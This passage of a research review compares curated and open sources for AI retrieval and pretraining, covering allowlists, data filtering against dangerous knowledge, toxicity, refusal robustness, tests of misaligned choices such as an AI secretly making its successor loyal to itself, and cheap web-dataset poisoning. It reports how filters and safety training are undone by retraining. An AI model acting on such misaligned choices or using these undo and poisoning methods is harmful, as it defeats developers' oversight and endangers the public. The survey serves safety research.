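Training experiments support only part of this argument. They show that adding slanted text changes the views a model expresses, that text from established news outlets can have this effect, and that scripted news has a larger effect than other news on the same events. The claim that a shorter list of sources narrows a model's range of views rests mainly on correlations and on experiments with retrieval. The claim that well-edited sources would represent more views fairly is still untested, because none of these studies trained matching models, one on an allowlist and one on an open crawl, and then asked people on each side of a dispute which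 model described their position better.

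## Field comparisons of curated and open retrieval

Changing what one finished model can look up is much cheaper than training two matching models, one on an allowlist and one on an open crawl. An operator can add or drop a source in a day, and readers can open the documents an answer cites. But a retrieval allowlist restricts the evidence a model can look up much more than the knowledge it can draw on.

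Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, show how much knowledge remains. They put five-option questions about same-day BBC stories to commercial chatbots. With web search, the chatbots they tested both ways answered 89–97% correctly. Without it they still managed 51–61%, although the events happened after their training had ended and guessing would score 20%. Background knowledge and a sense of which option was plausible took them a long way. A model with a short list of approved documents has the same resources, which help it interpret those documents but also let it add claims that none of them contains. (Retrieval can likewise hand a model knowledge that a filter removed before training.)

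### The Icelandic comparison

Einarsson and colleagues compared their two versions of Evrópuvefur from May to early July 2026. The curated version's vetted articles dated from 2011 to 2013. The comparison ended before Iceland's August referendum on resuming talks to join the EU, in which Icelanders voted no by 52.8% to 47.2%, according to The Brussels Times' *Iceland votes against EU membership talks* (2026).

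A language model wrote 287 questions covering the public debate, and each version answered all of them. Five reviewers then made 551 evaluations of 449 answers. The paper calls them domain experts, though they were social science students with a background in European affairs, including one doctoral student. They judged each answer on seven yes-or-no criteria and separately flagged any cited source they considered unfit.

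Reviewers flagged at least one source in 65 of the 187 web answers they read (35%). Of the 110 flags on web pages, 87 were for untrustworthiness and 23 for irrelevance. They flagged sources in 16 of 262 curated answers (6%). The two rates aren't comparable, because reviewers could flag curated articles only for being out of date, not for errors or bias. The 35% is also a share of answers, which cited 5.8 web pages on average, and reviewers flagged only about 10% of those pages.

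The table shows the percentage of evaluations in which an answer met each criterion. The last two columns exclude answers that did not address the question.

| Criterion | Curated, all | Web, all | Curated, answered | Web, answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers the question | 48.5 | 91.5 | – | – |
| Factually accurate | 71.0 | 80.7 | 89 | 85 |
| Reads well in Icelandic | 85.4 | 78.9 | 92 | 81 |
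| Publishable with minor edits | 52.4 | 67.3 | 87 | 72 |

The curated version's poor overall scores were mostly due to gaps in its articles. When the articles lacked the necessary material, the answer usually included a statement to that effect, which is arguably what a public service should provide. The reviewers partly agreed, since the figures imply that they would have published about a fifth of the curated answers that did not address the question. But similar wording appeared in 70% of all curated answers, including many that the reviewers accepted, so the model probably included these statements too often.

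When the curated version did answer, its answers were more often publishable, but the difference in accuracy was not statistically significant. Einarsson and colleagues treat this comparison as exploratory because the two versions answered different sets of questions, and the articles may have covered the easier ones.

Coverage and quality can be combined in one figure:

share of questions with a publishable answer = share answered × share of those answers that were publishable

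Multiplying coverage by quality gives 0.485 × 0.87 = 42% for the curated version and 0.915 × 0.72 = 66% for web search. If quality held up as the curated collection grew, it would have to cover about 76% of questions to match web search. That seems achievable for a subject as narrow as one country's relations with the EU, but much less so for a general assistant. The figures come from one service, one family of models and machine-written questions weighted towards reasoning, and real users may ask simpler questions.

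### What the reviewers objected to

Reviewers left comments explaining 77 of their flags on web pages. The most common complaints were that the outlet was partisan (17 comments), that the page was an opinion piece (16) or that the model should have cited a primary source (15). Few comments said that a page was wrong, and one reviewer flagged an unfamiliar site but noted that its information seemed correct. A flag therefore means that a reviewer, usually only one, objected to the kind of source. Two reviewers independently flagged a source on only six answers.

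The largest group of questions, 83 of the 287, concerned the positions people take in the debate. An opinion piece is good evidence of what opponents of EU membership think, even if it is weak evidence of how membership would affect fishing, as one reviewer noted about a page they had flagged elsewhere. The curated version failed to answer questions about positions in 59% of evaluations, its worst result for any type of question. This fits the worry that a trusted list narrows the range of views a system can report.

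The reviewers' own views may also have influenced what they flagged. They flagged Útvarp Saga, a broadcaster that opposes EU membership, more than any other outlet, and Einarsson and colleagues concede that specialists in EU affairs may lean towards the EU. However, the reviewers also objected to an article from the pro-EU European Movement as partisan.

Checking the answers without their sources would have missed part of the problem. Einarsson and colleagues conclude that an answer's fluency and topical fit don't indicate whether its sources are sound. This is a little too strong, because web answers with flagged sources did slightly worse than the others on all four criteria behind that claim, such as reading well in Icelandic (73% compared with 83%), and the sample was too small to rule out a real difference. The gap was much clearer in the reviewers' overall judgement, where they considered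 47% of the answers with flagged sources publishable, compared with 81% of the others.

### Asking for approved sources and enforcing them

The web version's instructions also included a list of nearly 100 trusted domains for the model to prefer. To measure the list's effect, Einarsson and colleagues ran all 287 questions twice more, once with the full instructions and once without the section on sources. The listed domains received 21% of citations with that section and 12% without it.

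Some of the other 79% complied with the instructions, which allowed other reputable sources where the list fell short, and an unlisted page isn't necessarily a bad one. But instructions alone can't restrict a system to approved sources, so a developer who wants that needs software to discard the other pages before the model reads them.

The quality of a list matters far more when the list is enforced. This one named 11 news sites, all publishing mainly in English, and left out RÚV, Iceland's public broadcaster. If the developers had enforced it, a service for Icelandic readers would have lost almost all Icelandic-language journalism. The list also included the Irish branch of the European Movement, although the same instructions warned against using advocacy groups as evidence.

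Masanneck, Epping and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Web Retrieval–Assisted Large Language Models With and Without Whitelisting*, put 130 neurology questions to three models from Perplexity, an AI search company. In one setting the models searched the open web, and in the other they could search only the websites of the American Academy of Neurology and its journals. Each model was asked each question four times per setting, and two neurologists graded the answers without knowing which setting had produced them.

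Restricting retrieval to curated sources helped the cheapest model most, raising its share of correct answers from 60% to 78%. The middle model rose from 80% to 88% and the most advanced from 81% to 89%. OpenEvidence, a medical service that searches only biomedical literature, scored 82%. Citing at least one non-professional page, such as a blog or a general health site, halved the cheapest model's odds of a better grade but had no significant effect on the most advanced model. The restriction hardly changed the share of outright wrong answers in the two stronger models, so most of their gain came from turning partly right answers into fully right ones.

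The test favoured the allowlist because the questions came from the Academy's own guidelines. The approved sites were almost certain to contain the answers, whereas the Icelandic collection often lacked them. Masanneck and colleagues suggest testing the same questions with European guidelines as the approved source, which would be fairer. For now, the two studies suggest that an allowlist works well only when its compilers know what people will ask.

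### The cost of curation and the cost of neglect

The deployed web version never cited RÚV in 287 answers, even though RÚV is Iceland's most widely used news source and the one the public rates as most independent of political interests. Curation did not cause this, since the model could cite any site. RÚV's absence from the trusted list does not explain it either, because in the later test the model cited RÚV 50 times with the list and 50 times without it.

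The test differed from the deployed system mainly in how it recorded citations, and the two ran a few days apart. Yet the deployed version also favoured outlets whose audiences lean to the right of the population, while the audiences of outlets cited in the test closely matched it. Small technical details, not a deliberate decision, seem to have made the service ignore the national broadcaster, and nobody would have noticed without an audit.

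British readers face a similar gap for a different reason. *Revealed* (2026), from the London think tank IPPR, reports a small test with 100 news queries. ChatGPT and Gemini never cited the BBC, which has tried to block AI companies from its content, while Google's AI Overviews used it in 52.5% of answers and Perplexity in 36%. The *Guardian*, which has a licensing deal with ChatGPT's developer, appeared in 58% of ChatGPT's answers. Publishers' decisions and private contracts shaped which sources appeared, and no one had vetted those sources for accuracy.

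Search can also miss a source that is open to everyone. *How Generative AI Redefines Personalization and Diversity in the Newsroom* (2026) gives the example of an investigation by the German outlet CORRECTIV into how much groundwater a factory may extract. GPT-6 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 could not find the figures, and Gemini 3 gave wrong ones. All three answered correctly once the researchers gave them the article's address. This is a single case, but it is consistent with the larger study of BBC stories, where retrieving the wrong source or no relevant source caused over 70% of errors. Suzgun and colleagues also found the lowest accuracy in Hindi, where the chatbots cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet.

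Iceland's curated version was also neglected, and nobody had updated its articles since 2013. An institution can fix that by paying for new articles, but the results by question type suggest that age doesn't explain the whole coverage gap. The curated version failed to answer in 55% of evaluations of questions about historical context, but in only 31% of those about the 2026 referendum. If age were the main problem, it should have failed more often on the referendum questions. There were only 12 of these, so the 31% figure is uncertain, but a collection of 670 articles was probably too small even when it was new. Expanding it would require experts to write in Icelandic, because small languages have little vetted text to add.

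### How AI search concentrates citations

Open retrieval favours some sources even without a formal list. Yang (2025), in *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems*, analysed 366,000 citations from people's conversations with AI search services. News outlets received 9% of them. The 20 most-cited outlets received 67.3% of the news citations from OpenAI's models, 31.9% of those from Google's and 28.5% of those from Perplexity's. Reuters alone received 22.8% of OpenAI's. An open system can therefore depend on almost as few news sources as a curated one, but with no published list of them.

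Whether AI search narrows people's reading depends on the baseline. Carragher and Carley (2026), in *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited*, compare AI citations with visits to news sites. They use a standard measure of market concentration,

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …

where each s is one outlet's share in percent. Ten outlets with 10% each give an HHI of 1,000. If one outlet has 55% and nine others have 5% each, the HHI is 3,250, which is as concentrated as a market with about three equal outlets. The citations were between 1.23 and 2.08 times as concentrated as the visits. AI systems also tended to cite state-controlled media when asked in the language of the state concerned.

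AI search services together seem to draw on a wider range of websites than ordinary search engines do. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines*, ran 55,936 queries through six AI services and through Google and Bing. The AI services spread their citations slightly more evenly over websites of all kinds, and 37% of the sites in the combined results appeared only in AI answers. *Characterizing Web Search in The Age of Generative AI* (2025) similarly reports that most AI services cite less popular sites than ordinary search returns. But Zhang and colleagues also found that an AI answer cited 4.3 pages on average, while a page of search results listed 10.3, so readers of any one answer see fewer sources.

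Open retrieval also draws on weaker material. Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to four AI services and ran the cited pages through a program that detects machine-written text. The program classified about 16% of the pages it could check as AI-generated, and the share ranged from 7.3% for ChatGPT to 27.8% for Copilot. The true share may be higher, because in a trial the program missed nearly a third of articles from sites known for AI-generated text. The 25 most-cited domains received 23.8% of all citations but hosted only 2.9% of the AI-generated pages.

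An allowlist of well-known domains would exclude nearly all of those pages. It would also exclude the small sites that people write themselves, most of which the services cited only once or twice. Machine-written text isn't always false, so an allowlist would be a crude way to improve accuracy.

### Labels and lists that readers control

Because of their concern about editorial control, Einarsson and colleagues discuss several milder measures than an approved list, none of which their study tested.

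One option is to disclose where the material behind an answer came from. Standards such as Content Credentials can attach a record of origin to a file, but that record does not show that the content is true. Readers may also not use the information. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) cites an experiment in which showing sources made people more confident in their answers. Checking the sources helped them judge when to rely on the AI, but they still relied on it too much. In 1,534 comparisons between pairs of AI answers, Yang found no significant link between which answer users preferred and the quality or political leaning of the news it cited, though users tended to prefer longer answers. Visible links could therefore increase readers' trust in answers more than their scrutiny of them.

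IPPR proposes standard "nutrition labels" that show where an AI news answer comes from, which leaves readers with less to check themselves. *Beyond "Made with AI"* (2026) compared two label designs, a graded score for provenance and a plain notice that AI had been involved. The score did more to help readers tell true from false, and one participant said the notice "seemed like a warning".

Einarsson and colleagues suggest that independent experts, rather than the institution giving the answers, could label how trustworthy each source is. These experts would face disputes over their labels, as Wikipedia's editors do over their ratings of news outlets. But a reader who disagrees with a label can still open the source, whereas an allowlist removes it.

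Readers could also choose the permitted domains themselves. Perplexity offers this setting to software developers, and Masanneck and colleagues used it in their experiment, but few mainstream chatbots have it. The CORRECTIV example suggests that the setting helps most when readers already know where to look. It would also let people limit a system to outlets they agree with. Masanneck and colleagues propose software that picks an allowlist for each question based on its subject and the user's role. This would make the choice easier but give the software's designers control over which sources are used.

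The easiest way to improve Evrópuvefur is probably to let the web version search the vetted articles as well. The researchers had left them off the trusted list so that they could study the rest of the web, and reviewers noticed several answers that cited a weaker page when a good Evrópuvefur article existed. The change would mainly improve the quality of the sources, since among the 179 questions that reviewers assessed in both versions, the curated version answered only eight that web search had not. Web search answered 82 that the curated version had not.

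## Experiments on whether removing harmful text makes models safer

The main safety argument for removing harmful text before training is that developers can't easily change what a model learned in pretraining the way they can change a retrieval list. Whether removal works depends on which of at least three goals a developer means by "safer".

A safer model can mean one that lacks dangerous knowledge, such as how to make a weapon, or one that does not produce abuse or comply with harmful requests. It can also mean one that does not choose misaligned actions, which go against the intentions of its developers or users, such as deceiving them or resisting a shutdown. Detailed technical knowledge comes from a fairly small set of documents, so a developer can hope to delete them all. Abuse, compliance and deception are tendencies that require little technical knowledge, and a model can learn them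 from many kinds of text.

The experiments in this section added particular kinds of text to an ordinary web corpus or removed them from it. None tested training only on a list of approved sources. The largest language models had 6.9 billion parameters, so they were far weaker than current commercial models.

### Removing dangerous knowledge

O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without the documents that their biology filters flagged. They tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions on subjects close to biological weapons, chosen to be harmless in themselves. A model can score 46% by always picking the longest answer, so the team dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model rated each answer separately, without seeing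 the alternatives. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, and filtering did not lower their scores on general knowledge and common sense.

A post-training method called circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal activity when it processes harmful text, at first worked about as well as filtering. When the researchers then acted as attackers and trained the models further, the filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text, more than ten times as much as models with only post-training defences could resist. Even harmless training on Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking, but it did not give the filtered models the harmful knowledge they lacked.

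Filtering did not stop the models from using information supplied in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and asked them with and without the abstract. The filtered models answered well when given the abstract. Adding circuit breaking largely prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the text. The researchers point out that someone who can find the right paper could read it themselves, so the model may add little. A company that keeps control of its model can also benefit from this ability, by connecting the model to a database of sensitive research for trusted users only.

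The team also tried teaching the models false biology. They had another AI model write incorrect versions of the scientific texts and mixed these into the last stage of training. This worked no better than filtering alone, and further training on the false texts often raised the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspect that the texts made the models familiar with the subject's vocabulary, which helped them guess.

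Deleting whole documents is crude, because a document may contain only a few sensitive sentences. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on FineWeb-Edu, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. A small classifier marked the medical tokens. In one version, these tokens stayed in the input, but the models were not trained to predict them. In another, a placeholder replaced them.

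Rathi and Radford expressed the effect as a slowdown:

slowdown = compute used to train the filtered model ÷ compute an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well

For the largest model, hiding medical tokens gave a slowdown of more than 7,000, meaning that it predicted medical text about as badly as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute. Removing medical documents gave a slowdown of about 30. The exact figure for hiding tokens is doubtful because training the largest model took only about 900 times as much compute as training the smallest, so the estimate seems to extend the trend line below any model the team trained. But the slowdown grew steadily with model size. The model with hidden tokens also scored around chance on two medical exams. Its biology score dropped slightly, and the researchers noticed no drop in other subjects.

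Theory predicts that larger models lose more when text is discarded, because they could have learned more from it. That loss is an advantage when the text is dangerous.

Filtering requires accurate labels for an enormous corpus, and *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes this as filtering's critical weakness. The paper proposes confining unwanted knowledge to a known part of the model during training and then removing that part, which is less affected by labelling errors. Rathi and Radford found that even a small rise in the error rate made their filter much less effective. A poor classifier could still work if it removed text aggressively and the model was large, but this also made the models worse at everything else.

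An allowlist would not solve the labelling problem. O'Brien and colleagues drew their list of banned terms from scientific texts, and most lists of trusted sources would include scientific journals. A developer worried about biological weapons would still have to filter the approved sources.

### How easily an attacker can undo the filter

A filter protects an openly released model only if the removed knowledge is hard to put back. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the computing needed to reverse the safeguard in the 6.9-billion-parameter models would cost less than $100, provided the attacker already had suitable data and knew how to train a model.

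O'Brien and colleagues accept that 10,000 steps is not much training, but argue that the data would be the obstacle, since building the harmless WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000. Dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble, though nobody has measured how much of it an attacker would need. Removing harmful text therefore protects best against people who lack the material and expertise, who are also the people a knowledgeable model would help most.

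Maiwald and colleagues tested the same approach on biology models, which learn from protein sequences instead of prose. They trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters on data with and without viral proteins. Filtering reduced performance on viral proteins, especially in larger models, and barely changed performance on other proteins. But retraining on the removed sequences restored the lost performance and cost at most about $80 in computing, even for the largest model. The removed sequences were easy to obtain in this case, so a lack of data would not have stopped an attacker.

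In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) followed Rathi and Radford's design, again with medicine as the stand-in, and trained models of up to about one billion parameters. They measured how many tokens of medical papers from PubMed a filtered model had to be trained on before it could predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model. The largest model needed only about 100,000 tokens after document filtering and 230,000 after token filtering. Token filtering therefore took about twice as much training to undo, a much smaller advantage than Rathi and Radford had found in their largest model.

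These numbers are much smaller than the 305 million tokens in the biology experiment, but the two tests measure different things. A model can get better at predicting PubMed papers by picking up their style before it has learned much medicine, but it needs to know the facts to answer questions correctly.

The most durable method Glarou and Jaggi tested uses the removed documents. After every 50 ordinary training steps, it takes one step in reverse on some of the medical text, which makes the model worse at predicting that text. The largest model then needed 2.09 million PubMed tokens to catch up, about 20 times as many as after document filtering. Its loss on general text was only 0.01 higher than the unfiltered model's, though it did somewhat worse on biology questions than the model with document filtering alone. A developer who collects only approved sources would have no rejected text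 for this method.

Removing dangerous knowledge is the strongest reason to filter training data. It lowers the risk from openly released models and works better as models get larger. Some risk remains from people who can give the model the missing documents or retrain it.

Filtering training data can also serve censorship. *Position* (2026) warns that alignment research is giving censors a toolkit, and notes that a model cannot produce information missing from its pretraining data unless someone later supplies it. Filtering and retraining take more resources than other forms of control, so the paper argues that only well-funded actors are likely to use them directly. But anyone who filters or manipulates a public dataset also affects other models trained on it, perhaps without their developers' knowledge.

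### Toxic text and abusive output

The evidence is less favourable to deleting abusive text. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* found that removing toxic text made models less toxic but worse at recognising toxicity. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) later asked whether that loss of recognition makes a model harder to correct after pretraining.

Their explanation relies on the idea that a model represents a concept, such as toxicity or politeness, as a direction in the space of its internal activity. A model has to represent more concepts than its space has dimensions, so some directions overlap. Li and colleagues define the entanglement of concept i as its largest overlap with any other concept:

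entanglement of i = the largest value of |v_i · v_j|, over all other concepts j

Here v_i and v_j are directions of length 1. Their overlap is 0 if they are at right angles and 1 if they lie along the same line. Suppose the toxicity direction has an overlap of 0.8 with the direction for frank talk about illness. Pushing the model one unit away from toxicity would also push it 0.8 units away from frank talk about illness, which would damage harmless answers.

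Some entanglement is unavoidable. For N concepts in a space of M dimensions, the average can't be lower than

√((N − M) / ((N − 1) × M))

The researchers first trained a toy model to represent 12 concepts in 4 dimensions, for which the minimum entanglement is 0.43. Concepts that were rare in the training data became more entangled than the others, but as the researchers added examples of them, their entanglement fell towards the average for the common concepts, about 0.8. If toxicity works the same way, a model that has seen little toxic text will not have a direction for toxicity that is well separated from those for other concepts.

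To test this on real text, they trained models with about one billion parameters on 20 billion tokens of C4, Google's filtered web corpus, mixed with posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for its abuse. The share of 4chan posts in the mixture ranged from 0% to 25% across the models. The amount of C4 text stayed the same, so the toxic posts did not displace any of it.

The team checked the models' internal representations with probes, which are simple classifiers trained to distinguish toxic statements from harmless ones using only the activity in one part of the model. Probes on the model trained with 25% 4chan text were more accurate on average than probes on the model trained without any. The difference was only about one percentage point, but probes reached high accuracy in more parts of the model, and those are the parts a developer would adjust.

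The researchers next measured how toxic the models' writing was. The models continued 3,000 prompts, many of them hostile to minorities or disabled people, and an automatic scorer rated the continuations from 0 to 100. The table compares the model trained on C4 alone with the one whose training data was 10% 4chan text, before and after several kinds of correction. Steering shifts the model's internal activity away from toxicity while it writes. Preference training trains the model to favour better answers over worse ones.

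| Correction | C4 only | 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Training on example answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Training on 4chan posts made the uncorrected model more toxic. But after every correction, it was less toxic than the model trained on clean text, though training on example answers had little effect on either model.

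Steering also makes the model worse at ordinary writing. Strong steering raised the 4chan model's loss on general web text from 2.62 to 3.23, which makes its toxicity score of 2.6 less impressive. The results with weak steering are more persuasive. With weak steering, the 4chan model was both less toxic and better at predicting text than the clean model was even with strong steering, with a toxicity score of 16.3 compared with 19.8 and a loss of 2.65 compared with 2.88.

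With steering, toxicity was lowest when about 10% of the training text came from 4chan. It rose at higher shares but stayed below the clean model's level. Li and colleagues expect the best share to differ for other models.

The researchers also attacked the models with prompts that a program had optimised to bypass their defences. With strong steering, the attack succeeded on 46% of 200 harmful requests for the clean model and 38.5% for the 4chan model, a gap of 15 requests that could easily be due to chance.

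It is also unclear whether the toxicity itself helped. 4chan posts are informal and conversational, unlike much of C4, and the models trained on them were given more text overall. The main comparisons did not include an equally informal but inoffensive forum. Adding a moderate amount of 4chan text improved general exam scores, which suggests that variety may have contributed.

*Detoxification for LLM* (2026) reports that detoxifying the corpus before training made models much less toxic and hardly affected their performance on other tasks. But the method slightly lowered the quality of the models' writing, and the paper warns that strong settings could make it more cautious and formulaic and weaken sarcasm and emotional intensity. Audits of toxicity filters found a similar narrowing of voices.

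Removing toxic text therefore makes a base model less likely to produce abuse, but it may make a finished assistant more likely to, because the model is harder to correct. Which effect matters more depends on who controls the model. A company that runs its own model can steer every answer, but someone who downloads an open model can turn the steering off, and a model trained on 4chan would then be more abusive than one trained without it.

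### Learning to refuse

A model can also cause harm in polite language, by helping with a request it should refuse. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) tested whether safer pretraining text makes models refuse more reliably. They used language models and a classifier to give each document a harm score from 0 to 5, then trained models with 1.7 billion parameters. One model was trained only on documents that scored 0.

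The researchers then gave all the models the same kind of safety post-training, after which nearly every harmful request failed. To test how robust this safety was, they trained the models a little further on school mathematics and tested them again. The table shows the attack success rate after this benign fine-tuning. Each of the last three rows adds something to the row above it.

| Pretraining text | Attack success rate |
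|---|---|
| Whole corpus | 38.8% |
| Only the safest documents | 43.8% |
| Safest documents and rewritten versions of riskier ones | 33.6% |
| Dialogues in which an assistant refuses harmful requests | 25.1% |
| Lessons explaining why such requests are harmful | 20.0% |

Training only on the safest text made the model less safe. Maini and colleagues conclude that a model never trained on harmful material doesn't learn how to respond to it. They rewrote harmful text to add context while keeping the information, for example by turning a web page about a lynching postcard into a conversation between a parent and child. They lowered the rate of successful attacks to 8.4% by also marking unsafe passages with a warning tag during pretraining and steering the finished model away from text likely to produce the tag.

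The rise from 38.8% to 43.8% is modest. The much larger fall that followed may have come more from repetition than from any understanding of harm, because the dialogues gave the model extensive practice at what the test measured. The safest documents are also a poor proxy for an allowlist, because an allowlist would include histories of slavery and the Holocaust, and court reports full of violence, much of which would score above 0.

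O'Brien and colleagues report that the filtered models did not consistently resist fine-tuning attacks better than unfiltered ones, and were also vulnerable to prompts containing several examples of harmful answers. In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained the full safety model on harmful instructions and answers. It then complied with more than 75% of harmful requests, or more than 60% with the steering method switched on.

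Li, Tang and colleagues argue that a model can learn to do harm from harmless text. To show this, they built an artificial world of drugs and their effects, called MedSafetyWorld, and trained models with 135 million parameters on about 2.5 billion tokens of text describing it. A statement could run from drug to effect ("drug B leads to heart failure") or from effect to drug ("heart failure can be caused by drug B"). The researchers treated only the second kind as dangerous, and only when the effect was harmful, because a poisoner could use it to choose a drug. They treated warnings about side effects as safe because patients need them.

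Removing every dangerous statement from the training data did not prevent dangerous answers. When an attacker wrote the first word of the model's reply, the model complied with 30.6% of harmful requests, and after benign fine-tuning it complied with 43.2%. The model had learned from side-effect warnings which drugs caused which harms, and from harmless examples how to reason backward from an effect to a drug. Rewriting the dangerous statements as warnings worked worse, with compliance rates of 43.0% and 62.0%.

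Removing every mention of a harmful effect brought both rates close to zero, but accuracy on ordinary medical questions fell from 73.46% to 53.89%. An allowlist would probably not remove all such mentions, because reputable drug guides list many side effects. Training on those guides would therefore be closer to using the milder filter, which failed.

The artificial world makes the problem look worse than it usually is. A model can reverse a simple fact about a drug in one step, but many dangerous tasks depend on details that it could not infer from safe text. That is probably why filtering worked well in the biology experiment. O'Brien and colleagues likewise suggest that filtering can suppress precise knowledge found in a small set of documents, but not general tendencies such as a willingness to comply.

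Li, Tang and colleagues propose inserting a short judgement, "safe" or "unsafe", at regular intervals in the training text. In the artificial world, they removed the dangerous statements, as the milder filter did, and added these judgements to the remaining text. This lowered the two rates to 7.6% and 2.2% without reducing accuracy. The judgements also worked in models with 1.7 billion parameters trained on real web text, as long as the developer controlled how customers retrained and used the model. Without that control, compliance after harmful fine-tuning rose from 7.0% to 79.5%, so the method offers little protection for open models.

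The timing of safety material may matter too. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) compared starting at different points in a 600-billion-token training run. Starting early caused no obvious loss of capability and seemed to produce slightly more capable models.

Rathi and Radford's medical experiments suggest that a model does not always need to have seen harmful material to refuse it. They trained their largest models to refuse health questions and answer everything else. The model from which medical tokens had been hidden refused health questions about twice as often as an unfiltered model, without refusing ordinary requests more often. The researchers suggest that unfamiliar words are easy to recognise, whereas toxic text uses ordinary words in hostile ways. However, the filtered models struggled to tell neurology from infectious disease, so a developer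 could not easily teach them to answer questions about one and refuse the other.

The model trained without medical documents did much worse, refusing ordinary requests almost as often as health questions. An allowlist also includes or excludes whole documents, so this result is the more relevant one to training only on trusted sources.

For refusals, just deleting harmful text seems to leave the risk about the same or raise it slightly. Adding examples of how to respond lowers the risk from ordinary users and accidental damage, but not from attackers who can retrain the model.

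### Choosing misaligned actions

The web contains a lot of writing, from science fiction to safety research, about AI systems that lie, seize power or turn on their makers. A model trained on it might learn to expect AI assistants to behave this way, and then do so itself. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Alignment Pretraining*, using models with 6.9 billion parameters. Their unfiltered model started from one that O'Brien and colleagues had trained, and Kyle O'Brien worked on both studies.

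To remove the existing discussion of AI, the team used a blocklist covering AI in general and sinister non-human characters such as HAL 9000. It flagged 9.3% of the main pretraining documents, which the team replaced with others from the same corpus. Two further models were trained on all the original text plus about 5.5 billion tokens of machine-written articles, stories and papers, roughly 1% of their training data. The AI systems in one model's added documents behaved badly, while those in the other's faced the same temptations and behaved well.

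The test had 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and offering one aligned and one misaligned action. In one question, an AI designing its successor can make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own goals. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote one group of questions from articles and podcasts on AI safety and another from textbook chapters. The added documents covered situations from the first group but none from the textbook group. The table shows how often each base model chose the misaligned action.

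| Training text | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Examples of bad behaviour added | 51% | 40% |
| Examples of good behaviour added | 9% | 6% |

Removing the discussion of AI lowered the rate of misaligned choices, and adding good examples lowered it far more. Doing both gave about the same result as adding good examples alone. Adding bad examples had a small effect on the article questions and none on the textbook questions.

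The 9% figure partly reflects preparation for the test. For each article question, the model could have read an average of 2,815 documents about AIs making the right choice in a similar situation. The textbook result shows that the effect did not come only from memorising answers to those questions, but it is a weaker check than it seems because a single AI model wrote both sets of questions, in the same two-option format and about the same broad dangers.

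The unfiltered model also started low, choosing the misaligned action 45% of the time on one set of questions and 40% on the other, when picking at random would give 50%. It may have understood the questions only weakly, in which case the added documents may have taught it to recognise the approved answer as much as they changed its tendencies. Tice and colleagues acknowledge that single questions cannot show what a model would do over a long task with real tools.

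Much of the difference remained after post-training. The team gave all four models the same examples and preference training, then told them to be helpful, honest and harmless. The model that had read good examples chose the misaligned action on 9% of the article questions. The filtered model did clearly worse, and the unfiltered model still chose the misaligned action on 34%.

After post-training, the model trained on text about badly behaved AIs was less misaligned than the unfiltered model. The researchers suggest that exposure to bad behaviour may have made the base model worse but easier to correct, as in the 4chan experiment. Post-training made the best model slightly worse, perhaps because the safety examples dealt more with toxic language and dangerous requests than with deception or power.

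Good examples still helped when they were added late in training. Finished models made misaligned choices 13.2% of the time when the examples were added throughout pretraining, and 15.2% of the time when they were added only in a short extra stage, about 1% of the training. A developer could therefore repair an existing model without retraining it from scratch.

The main drawback was lower capability. Over seven standard tests, the filtered model averaged 48% and the unfiltered one 49%. Adding good examples throughout training lowered the average to 45%, and the score on practical common sense fell from 66% to 55%. Adding them late in training gave an average of 47%. The team could not afford to repeat the training runs, so some of these differences may be due to chance. The good examples also did not prevent emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of unsafe answers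 starts to behave badly much more widely.

Removing text lowered the measured risk of misaligned choices, unlike in the refusal experiments. But an allowlist might not remove the right text. Reputable newspapers report on AI systems that misbehave, academic journals publish research on deception, and respected novels feature murderous machines. A strict list of trusted publishers would also exclude useful text unless the developer made an exception, because language models generated the documents that helped most and the refusal dialogues and moral lessons that Maini and colleagues used.

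## Risks that remain inside trusted sources

An allowlist keeps out most spam and propaganda sites, but any bad text that gets past it counts for more. Wikipedia supplied over 75% of the words in the training set of BERT, an influential 2018 language model. It supplied 1.5% of the Pile and, together with Wikibooks, 0.04% of Olmo 3's pretraining text, so one bad article had far more weight in BERT's training than in Olmo 3's. A developer with a short list also has to repeat the text, so the model may train on the same article a dozen times. Developers also have less reason to check the pages of a source that has already been approved, though the Common Pile's team filtered its pages anyway.

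### Planted text

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, asked whether an outsider could get chosen material into popular training sets. Many image collections are lists of web addresses rather than stored copies, so someone who acquires a domain after a curator has checked it can replace the images there. For $60, the researchers could have controlled 0.01% of the images in either of two large collections.

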